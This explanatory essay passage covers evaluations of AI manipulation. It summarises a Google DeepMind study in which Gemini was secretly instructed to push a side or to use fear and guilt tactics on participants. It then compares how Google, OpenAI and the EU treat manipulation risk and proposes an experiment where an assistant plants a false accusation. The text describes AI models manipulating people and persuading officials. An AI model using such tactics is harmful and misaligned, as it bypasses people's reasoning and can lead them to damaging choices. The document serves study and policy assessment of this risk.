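Companies also test models for manipulation before release. The most detailed published example is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which appeals to it.

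Each participant considered whether to support a public policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements to take. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group read cards that favored one side. Another talked with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side but not to deceive. The third talked with a Gemini that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

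The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

| Area and outcome | Cards | AI with a secret goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
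| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had a large effect on financial choices and a smaller one on policy opinions. On health, it did better than the cards only at changing opinions, and only when it had instructions to manipulate. The differences in giving to campaign groups and paying for supplements could easily be due to chance.

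The cards were one-sided, so these numbers measure what a conversation adds to biased reading material. They would probably be larger if the comparison were with no persuasion at all. The results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so it is risky to test a model in one country and assume the results hold everywhere.

Akbulut and colleagues separate a model's *efficacy*, how much it changes what people believe and do, from its *propensity*, how often it uses manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the AI given only a secret goal. Yet the two versions had about the same effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more.

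Counting manipulative tactics therefore can't replace measuring the effects on people. The counts are also uncertain, because the AI model that made them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones.

Efficacy here is an average effect and propensity is how often the model behaves badly, so neither measures the rate of severe harm. For good ethical reasons, participants could lose no more than a small bonus, and the researchers told them the truth at the end. Even if the researchers had followed all 6,812 people who talked with the AI and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 under the 3/*n* rule.

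### What companies and the EU treat as dangerous

Google DeepMind began treating manipulation as a possible severe risk in September 2025, when it announced a threshold for it (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this would be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to document its case that the remaining risk is acceptable. It still calls the threshold exploratory.

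To apply this standard, the company has to imagine a scenario in which someone misuses the model and judge how much harm to expect. Experiments like the one with Gemini can inform that judgment, but an average effect doesn't translate directly into an amount of harm. The word "systematically" also suggests an effect on many people. On a strict reading, a model that left almost everyone unaffected but persuaded one general to give a disastrous order might not meet the standard, although the expected harm could be enormous.

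Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning fits mass persuasion reasonably well, but it fits the persuasion of a single official much less well, because an official's order can take effect within minutes.

An early version of OpenAI's safety framework listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might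 now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

The new criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) help explain why persuasion is a poor fit. The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that reversed a presidential election wouldn't meet that definition unless the new president's decisions caused harm on that scale. Slow changes in opinion also aren't immediate, and propaganda isn't new.

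Persuading an official to start a war would meet the criteria for severity and irreversibility, but nobody has a good way to measure how likely that is. OpenAI's framework still covers part of the subject, because its list of abilities that need more research includes carrying out long tasks such as cyberattacks without human direction, which can involve tricking people into giving access. This applies more to the employee with the password than to the voter or the judge.

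Like Google's threshold, these criteria are used to judge scenarios. They wouldn't detect a small average effect across an electorate, however close the election, and they don't require the company to count severe cases among its users.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that distort someone's behavior if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Harm to a single person can be enough, so the ban can apply whatever the average effect on users.

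The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, is broader. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess harmful manipulation as one of four major risks of their most advanced models. This risk includes attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it covers both elections and individual officials. Here too, companies work from scenarios, and they set their own levels of acceptable risk.

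The adviser argument needs a different test. Researchers could have former officials and legislative staff work on simulated cases for a month with an assistant that is nearly always right, then have the assistant make one false accusation against a colleague. They would count how many participants acted on the accusation without checking it, and whether having one human colleague with separate information changed that number. With 250 participants, if 20% acted without checking, the 95% confidence interval would be about 15% to 25%, which is precise enough to tell a rare lapse from a common one.
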